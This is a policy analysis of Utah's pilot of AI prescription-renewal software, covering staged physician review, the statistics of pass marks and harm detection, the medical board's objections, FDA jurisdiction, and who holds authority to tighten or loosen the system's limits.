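The error rates used to set a risk threshold are partly guesswork until a system has dealt with real patients. Under Utah's agreements, doctors therefore check every decision at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. This is a sensible way to start, but 250 cases provide weaker evidence than one might expect, and Doctronic's published agreement doesn't specify how well its system must perform to move to the next stage.

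### The stages in three pilots

Under Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the order goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends the orders itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine outcomes once a year.

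Legion's psychiatric pilot also has stages of 250 and 1,000, followed by monthly random samples. Nolla's acne pilot is smaller. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients and a second stage of 500, in which a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them. Weekly reviews of a sample follow.

Daily review is a good idea, but Doctronic's contract doesn't require it. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that clinicians would review second-phase prescriptions "soon after" the system issues them, but the contract sets no deadline. If a doctor finds a mistake in a 30-day renewal the morning after it is issued, the patient will have taken only a tablet or two, but after three weeks she will have taken most of them.

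Legion also has pass marks. Physicians must agree with its system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no pass marks. The first phase measures the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds satisfaction and speed.

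None of these measures has a numerical target. Yet the Utah Office of AI Policy says in its FAQ that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it advances, and that the published agreements contain the standards. The parties may have set figures for Doctronic elsewhere. If they haven't, they could decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. The approval rate especially needs a target range, because a high rate could mean that the system handles routine requests well or that it approves too much.

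The Office has since changed the rule for when Doctronic leaves the first phase. It says the whole pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions, but each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, the system could have advanced to the next phase for blood thinners based on correct renewals of antihistamines.

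The FAQ doesn't define the groups. If they are the classes in the formulary, there are at least nine, so the full list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions. Some of these classes contain very different drugs. The class for blood thinners includes both aspirin and apixaban, and the class for inflammation and pain includes both antihistamines and prednisone. If most of the 250 prescriptions for blood thinners were for aspirin, apixaban could advance with hardly any testing. The Office could prevent this by setting a minimum number of prescriptions for each high-risk drug.

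Seven months into the pilot, while it was still in its first phase, Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. That would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000. But the contract requires a review of every decision, and the Office's list of amendments doesn't include this change. According to the FAQ, Doctronic's term ends in October 2026 and any extension requires a decision by the Office. The FAQ doesn't record an extension or a move to the second phase.

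### What a passing score shows

To pass its first stage, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements, because five out of 250 is exactly 2%. Four out of 250 is 1.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If physicians would disagree with a share p of all the system's decisions in the long run, its chance of passing is

sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

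where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of 250. The second stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same formula applies with those numbers.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

A system with a 3% rate passes the first stage about one time in eight, even though the pass mark is meant to exclude it. If the company could try three times, the system would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once, so the agreement should limit the number of attempts or require more cases after a failure.

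The second stage is a much better test, but patients get the medicines before anyone reviews the prescriptions. Among 1,000 renewals, a system with a 3% disagreement rate would issue about 30 that a doctor would have disputed. Legion's reviewers don't have to wait for all 1,000, because the tenth disagreement means failure, and such a system would reach it after about 330 cases.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system has one patient's history wrong, it may get all of that patient's prescriptions wrong, so 250 prescriptions from 120 patients are weaker evidence than 250 from 250 different patients.

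Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so measuring it takes far more cases. If none of n patients suffers serious harm, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm. That is 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24%, or about 1 in 400, after 1,250. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

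Even 0.24% makes the software look safer than the evidence supports, because a doctor can stop a bad renewal during the first 250 cases. A lack of harm in those cases shows that the system and the doctor are safe together. Only the next 1,000 cases test the system alone, and they give a limit of 0.3%.

The state also has to find out about the harm. The contract requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may not think to tell the company that renewed her tablets. Someone could call patients a month after each renewal to ask about problems. The state would then need a comparison group, because some patients have bad outcomes however they get their medicine. If 2% of people on a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year regardless of who renews it, 1,000 patients followed for three months would have about five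 serious bleeds.

The third phase is the weakest test. If the service handles 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 50 cases. If 20 of the 1,000 renewals are wrong, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them. A drug that makes up 1% of renewals would appear in the sample about once every two months. Reviewing most of the renewals for blood thinners and very few for antihistamines would make more sense.

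### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both quote its data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of those. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of these overly cautious.

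The 97% comes from a lenient way of counting. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those requests for information, and the renewal counted as an agreement if either doctor found it appropriate. The second opinion could only raise the agreement rate, because the 91% weren't reviewed again. Under this rule, two doctors who decided by tossing coins would reach 75% agreement.

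The second physician seems to have sided with the AI in about six of every nine disputed cases. Perhaps the first reviewers were too cautious, or doctors differ a lot on cases like these. It would help to know how often the reviewers agree with each other. The State of Utah told the medical board in its slides that the reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other", but gave no figure. That figure can't be calculated from the second opinions, because they cover only disputed cases. Measuring it would require two physicians to review the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

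Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first test. Agreement of 91% means about 22 disagreements in 250 cases, and Legion is allowed four. Even 97% would be too low. Legion's narrower list of medicines may produce fewer disagreements. But if competent doctors disagree with each other on more than 2% of renewals, even an excellent system couldn't pass Legion's test reliably. The state should measure agreement between doctors before it sets a pass mark.

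An agreement rate also needs a baseline. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the first reviewers accepted about 66 of those. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the reviewers would also have renewed about nine of the 28 that the AI escalated. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors about 74% of the time. Doctronic's system agreed with them about 85% of the time, counting both renewals and escalations. This is clearly better than renewing everything, but less impressive than 97%.

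How serious the disagreements are matters as well as how many there are. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements on a published medical risk scale, and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are reassuring, although the company produced them itself. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

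There was much less evidence about benefits. The Office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety data first and data on economic and public health outcomes later. The Office had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock availability and help in several languages but had no robust measurements. This makes it hard to decide how much caution is too much, because that depends partly on what happens to patients who wait.

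### Whether agreement shows that the system is safe

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. It argued that concordance rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses important clinical problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works less well for underserved groups.

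The College is right about concordance, mainly because the AI and the doctor can make the same mistake. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient forgets to mention that a hospital doctor stopped one of her medicines. The AI doesn't ask the question that would have reminded her, the reviewer sees nothing wrong in the history, and both approve the renewal. The pilot records an agreement, so nobody scores the case for risk.

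The College also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A pilot could measure this by hiding the AI's recommendation from the reviewer in a random half of cases. If doctors approved 91% of the renewals when they saw the recommendation and only 84% when they didn't, they would be approving some renewals out of deference to the AI.

Concordance in ordinary cases is even weaker evidence of how a system handles dangerous ones, because dangerous cases are rare. If 2% of requests were unsafe, a program that renewed everything would pass Legion's first stage 44% of the time, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Testers can get much better evidence by inventing patients with hidden problems, such as a new pregnancy or a drug interaction. If the system catches the problem in all 300 such cases, it probably misses fewer than 1% of problems of that kind.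 An outside team has already tried to make Doctronic's system fail and reported potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users.

The Utah Department of Commerce gave the state's fullest answer to this kind of criticism in its reply to the medical board, two months before the College's letter. The department argued that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that reviewers were analysing each disagreement and scoring its risk, and that the system had to show consistent safety before the second phase. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks.

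These are good answers to concerns about the first phase. But the College objects mainly to what comes next, and scoring disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the doctor shares. The state has since done more to address the demand for independent evidence. According to its FAQ, the Office verifies key figures from the companies, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

The College's case also has weak points. The College treats the renewals that reviewers questioned as a reason for continued physician involvement, but the second physician usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. The College also wants evidence from real clinical settings before the system acts alone, but doesn't specify how many cases or what error rate would be enough. Doctors who renew prescriptions from a busy queue have never had to supply such evidence. The evaluation should therefore include ordinary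 clinics for comparison, although the lack of evidence about doctors doesn't make the AI system safe.

### Assessing an AI system like a doctor

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers a broader test than agreement on individual cases. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* describes a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians qualify. A device would first have to meet benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

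Utah's slides for the medical board include a similar idea, a licensing model in which the FDA evaluates an AI system's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division then enforces the rules as it does for doctors. Utah's three phases already resemble a residency, in which a new doctor works under close supervision and gradually gains independence.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam can test a small part of medicine because a person who answers difficult questions about kidney disease can usually be trusted with easier ones. An AI system may answer the hard questions and then fail on something that no doctor would get wrong. A flaw in the software can also affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. And a company can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name.

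On the other hand, software is much easier to test. Testers can give it 10,000 cases in a day, change one detail at a time, and repeat the whole test after every update. A competency test for renewals should therefore include many versions of the same dangerous case, with the warning sign stated plainly in some and only hinted at in others.

The FDA still has to choose whom to compare a device with. One option is a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and another is the median clinician in practice. Suppose the median clinician agrees with the panel on 90% of renewals. A system that agreed with the panel on 91% would be slightly better than ordinary care but would still depart from the panel on 9% of renewals. The claim that Utah's reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other is closer to the median-clinician standard, while Legion's 98%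 is closer to the panel standard.

The median clinician is a reasonable standard for routine renewals, since most patients would otherwise see an ordinary doctor. That standard is too low for hard stops such as suicidal thoughts. If typical clinicians miss many of the hints, a system that misses just as many shouldn't pass, because an automated check can easily ask every patient about suicidal thoughts every time.

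### When to tighten or widen a limit

Once results come in, it should be easier to tighten a limit than to widen it. Suppose the state accepts serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 renewals. A system with exactly that rate would still have about a 12% chance of causing at least one such harm in 1,250 renewals, so a single case doesn't prove that the limit is wrong. But having doctors review renewals of the drug involved for a few weeks is a small burden compared with repeating a dangerous mistake. Widening a limit exposes more patients to risk, so it should require evidence from many more cases.

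It helps to agree on the triggers before anything happens. For a renewal system, they might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A renewal may have caused serious harm | Review that drug before issue while doctors investigate |
| Disagreements pass the agreed number | Stop the current phase |
| A regulator publishes a new warning about a drug | Escalate every request for it until someone updates the rule |
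| The company changes the model | Rerun the stored test cases, and review before issue if important answers change |
| Doctors call many escalations of one kind needless | Try a looser rule on past cases, then on new ones with review before issue |

The state now asks applicants for part of such a plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requests benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a protocol for going back when performance declines or patients have adverse events. Doctronic's agreement describes only the moves to later phases. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the Office can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. An inadequate plan voids the agreement. The Office can also order changes or end the pilot at any time. Returning one group of drugs to the first phase would be a useful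 middle course, and the Office is more likely to do that promptly than to cancel a whole programme.

The pressure to widen Doctronic's limits will probably come from the needless escalations. The company has talked about tuning the system to approve more, though the state's data sheet shows that the Office isn't in a hurry. Suppose a looser rule removed eight of the nine needless escalations in every 100 requests, but also one of the 19 that doctors considered justified. Over 1,000 requests, 80 patients would avoid a wait and 10 would get a renewal that a doctor would have stopped. That might be acceptable for antihistamines but not for apixaban, so the company should tune the rule for each drug separately.

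According to its FAQ, the Office writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That is hard to achieve because every escalation takes a doctor's time, which somebody has to pay for. The state should therefore require the company to report any looser rule, the test results that support it, and the new escalation rate.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once its system has proved safe. Good results with tablets wouldn't show that the system can handle injections, which raise new questions about technique and storage. Under the amended agreement, the Office could treat injectable medicines as a new group that starts in the first phase.

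### The drug rules proposed in May 2026

Limits can also change because experts spot a problem before the data do. After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy consulted clinical experts and proposed new safeguards in its May memo. These had different outcomes:

| Medicines | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
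| Flecainide | Remove from the formulary | Adopted |
| Other drugs for irregular heart rhythm | Remove for the same reason | Not among the announced changes |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Screening questions, shorter first supply, laboratory values and physician visits | Not among the announced changes |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; physician visits for long-term prednisone | Not among the announced changes |
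| Chlorthalidone | Blood panel and physician visit | Not among the announced changes |

The FAQ confirms that flecainide is no longer on the formulary, and neither is butalbital, which the memo didn't mention. The only other change it announces to Doctronic's contract is the rule about medication groups. The state's slides also mention a "clarification of process on certain drugs", which may refer to the blood thinners and steroids, but they don't specify the drugs or the safeguards. Under the contract, Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the Office prescribes, so it may be applying some of these rules without a formal amendment.

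The proposal for blood thinners would change the most. Besides visible bleeding, the screening questions would cover signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. At the day-90 visit, a physician would check the patient's kidney function and decide whether she still needs the drug.

Asking whether she still needs the drug is especially useful because some patients take a blood thinner for only a few months after a clot, and one who feels well could easily keep renewing it. Symptom questions wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a concordance rate if the reviewer also assumed the treatment was meant to continue.

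For long-term prednisone, the memo proposes a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter to check blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function. A 90-day first supply would run past the first visit, so the rule would also have to limit the first renewal to 60 days. The proposal is otherwise sensible because the drug's harms build up slowly, and a patient may not notice them in time to report them to the system.

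The Office was right to propose these changes without waiting for an injury. A pilot this size might never include a patient who bleeds because of a mistaken renewal, but doctors already know how that can happen.

### Keeping track of versions

After any change to the system, earlier results may no longer describe it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings, and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training, so the system may have changed several times during the first phase. If the company replaced the model after case 200, only 50 cases would test the current one. Even if none of those 50 cases involved serious harm, the true rate could still be 6%.

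It is better to allow corrections during each phase than to freeze the system and leave patients exposed to known faults. The company should number each version and record which one handled each case. After a change, it can rerun the stored cases and have doctors examine those where the system's output differs. This can't fully replace new cases, because the new version might ask the same patient different questions and get different answers.

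The entry for each version should list its rules, formulary, model and instructions. It should also give the date, the reason for the change, the evidence, and the person who approved it. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point, which would help, but anyone reconstructing a case also needs to know which rules applied that day.

Utah's public record falls short of this. The FAQ lists the changes to Doctronic's contract without dates, and the signed agreement still includes flecainide and butalbital in its formulary. The May memo links flecainide to concerns about drugs for irregular heart rhythm, but readers have to find that explanation for themselves. For flecainide, a proper entry could be as short as this:

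```
CHANGE     Flecainide removed from the formulary
VERSION    Formulary 1.0 -> 1.1
EFFECTIVE  [date and time]
REASON     Board members' concerns about drugs for irregular
           heart rhythm
SOURCE     Policy Memorandum, 6 May 2026, section 7
APPROVED   [name and date]
TESTS      Flecainide requests now go to a physician;
           answers for all other drugs unchanged
PATIENTS   Contact everyone whose last flecainide renewal came
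           through this service, and offer a physician visit
           before the supply runs out
```

The last line is easy to forget. A patient who renewed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, through Doctronic in April may come back in July with two tablets left, and stopping the drug suddenly can be dangerous. The company knows who these patients are and roughly when their supplies will run out, so it can contact them before the new limit takes effect.

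## Who has the authority to set the limits

A good record of changes lists who approved each one, but that helps only if they had the authority to do so. In Utah, Doctronic proposed the limits on its own system, two state agencies approved them, and the board that oversees the state's doctors found out from the news. Patients, pharmacists, hospitals and the federal government also have some claim to a say in the limits.

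### Who can loosen a limit

Some of these groups can loosen limits that already exist, while others can only add stricter ones of their own.

| Who | What they can decide | Which limits they can loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Federal law, including the FDA's powers | Federal limits |
| State legislature | Who may prescribe in the state, and who may suspend that rule | State limits |
| FDA | What evidence a medical device needs before sale | Its own, within federal law |
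| Utah's AI office, jointly with the licensing division | Whether one company may operate without a particular state rule | Named state rules, temporarily |
| Medical Licensing Board | What to recommend | None |
| Hospital or clinic | Whether to use a system, for which patients and with what review | Its own |
| Vendor | How the software works within the agreement | Its own |
| Model developer | How to train the model, and which uses to permit | Its own |
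| Clinician or pharmacist | Whether to question or stop a prescription | None |
| Patient | Whether to use the service, and when to ask for a doctor | None |

From the hospital down, everyone can tighten the limits set above them but not loosen them. For example, a clinic could require a doctor to review every renewal of a blood thinner even if the state didn't. The clinic could later drop its own requirement, but it could never let the software renew opioids.

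This order stops working when the higher limit is vague. For example, Doctronic's published agreement doesn't define the complexity thresholds for referring a case to a doctor, so in practice the company chooses them. Its co-founder has talked about tuning the system to approve more, and the company may be able to do that without breaking any published limit.

A layer can also be missing. When a hospital buys software, its own staff usually evaluate it first, but Doctronic deals directly with patients. Once its doctors stop approving prescription renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only clinician outside the company who sees one before the patient takes the tablets.

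Model developers have more influence than their place in the table suggests. They can forbid a use in their terms or train a model to refuse it. A new model can also change how often a system escalates, even if the vendor keeps the same rules.

In the EU, lawmakers set the duties for high-risk AI systems but leave companies and standards bodies to set most of the numerical thresholds. Until the postponed duties take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, hospitals and vendors have more freedom to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system, though existing laws on medical devices and data protection still apply. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that EU rules also leave open practical questions about what counts as a material change to a system and who must oversee the system after approval.

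### Amending and ending Utah's agreement

The pilot began when Doctronic approached the state, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company then wrote the proposal that became Schedule B, which contains nearly all the safety rules. A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the Utah Office of AI Policy and the industry's regulator must both approve them, according to the Office's FAQ. The Office can't grant an agreement alone, and the director of the licensing division also signed Doctronic's.

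The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic divides later decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who can make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safeguard | The Office | None stated |
| Change the company's proposal | The Office's director | In writing, after consulting the licensing division |
| Change the rest of the contract | The parties together | A signed document |
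| Extend the pilot | The Office | The company asks at least 30 days before the term ends |
| End the pilot | The Office or Doctronic | None, at any time and for any reason |

The state therefore has ample power to tighten the limits, but its director can also loosen most of them because they are in the proposal. For example, he could cut reviews in the second phase from every case to one in ten. He would have to consult the licensing division but wouldn't need its consent. A general clause in the contract requires signatures for any change, so Doctronic could argue that it has to sign too. That would be little protection against a looser limit, because the company would usually be glad to sign. These clauses don't require the Office to tell the medical board or the public first.

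Doctronic has the right to leave, but if it closed the service tomorrow, some patients would have a few days of tablets left and no doctor. The termination clause removes the company's legal protection immediately but doesn't cover these patients. Requiring notice, or one last doctor-reviewed renewal for anyone about to run out, would be an easy improvement.

The extension rules are also inconsistent. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows up to two extensions. Either way, Doctronic needed to request one by late September 2026 to continue beyond October.

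### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, more than ten weeks after signing the agreement. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, said that he and his colleagues learned of it from news reports of the launch. Speaking only for himself, he told the Associated Press that the state had essentially informed the board that it had no say (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to the same report, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme.

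Zach Boyd, the Office's director, explained the safeguards at the board's March meeting. But on 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to renewing prescriptions without a clinician's reassessment and to how the state had approved the pilot. Its members wrote that people with medical backgrounds must review every such proposal before it takes effect, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden this duty. They also offered to help the Office find safer ways to use AI. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, so the signatories may still not have known that the state had signed it the previous October.

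The state refused the next day. Replying for the Utah Department of Commerce, Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, wrote that the Legislature had created the Office in 2024 to run this kind of trial. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. They also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians still approved every renewal. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the result and described the board's role as advisory.

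Their best argument was that physicians still approved every renewal. Suspending the pilot would have cut off its patients to prevent unsupervised renewals that hadn't started yet. The board's case was also weak in places, because its members named no drug or specific fault in the software and gave no evidence for the charge about money.

But the state's answer about consultation was much weaker. The advisory board couldn't advise on the agreement because nobody had shown it to them. The clinicians who did review the plan were no substitute, because the Office chose them and the reply doesn't list the suggestions the Office rejected. The state also wasn't quite neutral. It may have had no financial stake in Doctronic, but fostering innovation is one of the Office's official objectives.

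Boyd and Steinagel also criticized the board for acting outside a public meeting. The complaint was reasonable, because Utah's open-meetings law exists to let people watch public bodies reach decisions. But it would have been more convincing if the state had told the board about the agreement before the launch.

The board has gained influence since then, although the pilot continued. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals before approval. In slides for the board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 of these proposals. The Office also addressed board members' concerns about particular drugs in its May memo, and it removed flecainide from the formulary. The Office describes the licensing boards' role as "substantial" in its FAQ.

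None of this gives the board a vote. It can pass on the American College of Physicians' objections to autonomous renewals, but it can't act on them. Meanwhile, the state has gone beyond renewals. In October, Nolla announced that Utah had authorized its software to issue first prescriptions for acne. The software can advance to the next stage only with the state's written approval, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

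### Whether the FDA has a say

In the US, states decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. Software that prescribes drugs could reasonably fall under either authority. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

The FDA has so far left autonomous AI prescribing to Utah. A commentary quoted by Deseret News (2026) in April said the agency had indicated that these systems were outside its scope. By July, the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't authorized any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central.

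Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, called the FDA's silence "quite stunning", because makers of medical devices normally have to show that their products are safe and effective before wide use. Utah treats renewing a prescription as a doctor's job but has waived the licence requirement, and the FDA hasn't treated the software as a device. Because of this gap, Doctronic hasn't needed a doctor's qualifications or the evidence required of a device.

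The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 made the agency's position harder to interpret. One of the paper's examples of fully autonomous software is a system that prescribes drugs without a clinician, which is an odd choice if such systems are outside the agency's scope. The FDA may be reconsidering, or it may just want ideas about products it doesn't yet regulate. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that the FDA may need new powers for the monitoring afterwards. That matters for a system like Doctronic's, whose mistakes may appear only after months of use.

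Companies can also take advantage of the uncertainty. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, some deliberately design their products to avoid FDA jurisdiction, for example by calling them wellness tools. Others can choose among states. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly for its "most mature AI sandbox". Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. A state that asks for more evidence may lose pilots to one that asks for less. But strictness needn't drive every company away, since Oskowitz praised Utah for being data-driven.

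Utah's agreement wouldn't protect Doctronic if the FDA changed its position. The contract leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits. The FDA could therefore impose a stricter limit that Utah couldn't loosen.

In October 2025, a JAMA report recommended expanding the FDA's oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. Congress could settle whether autonomous prescribing software is a device. Until it does, the answer depends largely on how the FDA's current leaders choose to interpret the law.

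### Competing claims to decide

Doctors claim authority because they know what can go wrong. Smith says that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. The American College of Physicians says a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication. This knowledge has already proved valuable in Utah, where board members helped get flecainide off the list.

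Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to health workers' economic fears. Such fears would be understandable, because Oskowitz expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients. But a doctor's financial interest doesn't make a warning about flecainide wrong. The Cicero Institute isn't disinterested either, as its founder also co-founded the AI software company Palantir.

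A better objection is that doctors' medical knowledge covers only part of the question. They can estimate how many patients will bleed after a mistaken renewal of apixaban, but they have no special authority to decide how many bleeds are acceptable in return for getting tablets to people who would otherwise go without. They also mostly meet people who managed to get an appointment, so they may underestimate the harm to those who didn't.

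That trade-off is a good reason to involve elected officials. Utah's Legislature created the Office, receives its annual public report and can change its powers. Voters can remove legislators who accept too much risk, but not Doctronic's executives or the state's doctors.

However, the Legislature approved only a process for suspending rules. It never voted on whether software should renew blood thinners, whereas earlier lawmakers did vote to require a licence for prescribing. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that applicants argue the Legislature probably never intended to block their kind of technology. That may be true, but it is a guess about what lawmakers would have wanted in a case they hadn't imagined. Bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere would give a clearer mandate by licensing AI medical services directly, though a legislature would still be badly placed to choose the number of days between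 blood tests.

Hospitals can claim to know their own patients. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published advice that hospitals should treat local testing as "nonnegotiable", because experience with Epic's sepsis model showed that a vendor's good results may not hold locally. A hospital can also discover that its laboratory results arrive too late for a rule that depends on them, a problem that a national regulator would probably miss.

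But local testing is expensive, and many hospitals repeat the same work. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed intravenous antibiotics. By then the doctor already suspected an infection, so the warning was of little use. Several health systems deployed the model, and hospitals still have no way to compare such basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale. A small rural clinic is even less likely to find this kind of fault. Local authority therefore works best for tightening the limits on systems that someone else has already tested for everyone.

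Companies know the most about how their systems work. Only Doctronic can easily see which questions its software handles badly or how a new threshold would have changed past decisions, so it makes sense for the company to propose the limits. But it also profits from loose limits, and Utah had little independent evidence to check its claims against. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Both co-founders co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis rather than prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

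Finally, patients have a claim to set the limits because they bear the risk. An adult who can't see a doctor for two months could sensibly accept a small chance of a mistake to get blood-pressure tablets today. If she understands the risk, it seems paternalistic for a medical board or an agency to refuse on her behalf.

She may not understand it, though. The contract requires Doctronic to tell her that she is talking to an AI system, how it will use her data, and where she can complain. The contract doesn't require it to say how often doctors question the system's decisions or whether a doctor will see hers. One more sentence would help, such as "In early tests, doctors wanted more information on about 9 of every 100 renewals this system recommended."

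Consent wouldn't be sufficient even if patients were well informed. A patient with two tablets left has little choice, and she can only accept or reject a threshold someone else chose for everyone. Patients could help choose it if they had seats on Utah's advisory group, but the state's partial list of 12 members includes a partner in a venture capital firm and identifies nobody as a patient representative.

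It makes sense to divide the decision according to these strengths. Clinicians and independent testers should estimate how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does. Elected officials, or people who answer to them, should decide how much of that harm is acceptable, after hearing from patients. The company can then propose a threshold that meets that standard, and hospitals, pharmacists and patients can set stricter limits in their own cases.

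### Gottlieb's plan for academic medical centres

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The law would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

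The proposal follows from an earlier worry about the FDA. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* argues that the agency may classify software as a device based on how sophisticated its analysis is rather than how doctors use it. That could keep useful tools out of electronic health records, where they could combine a patient's test results, notes and history.

Lighter federal rules make sense for academic centres. The people who build a model there work near the doctors who use it, and the hospital can follow what happens to its patients. The hospital also risks its reputation and money if the model harms someone. A company that sells the same software to 500 hospitals has much less contact with the patients.

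The main difficulty is that the hospital would develop the model, use it and possibly judge whether it works. A research team that has spent three years on a model will be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. Congress would also need to define where the special treatment ends. A university might share its model with a rural clinic it owns, then with a partner hospital and a start-up founded by its researchers. The model should probably lose its special status as soon as it leaves the hospital that tested it, because the test results may not apply to other patients.

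Gottlieb's plan shows that local authority is easier to defend when the institution that sets a limit also sees the results and bears the consequences of its mistakes. The plan wouldn't settle the dispute in Utah, though, because Doctronic is a commercial company with no hospital backing it.

### Who pays when a limit fails

Doctronic's original terms of service separated setting the AI's limits from paying for its mistakes. They denied any doctor–patient relationship, disclaimed liability for malpractice, and capped damages at as little as $200.

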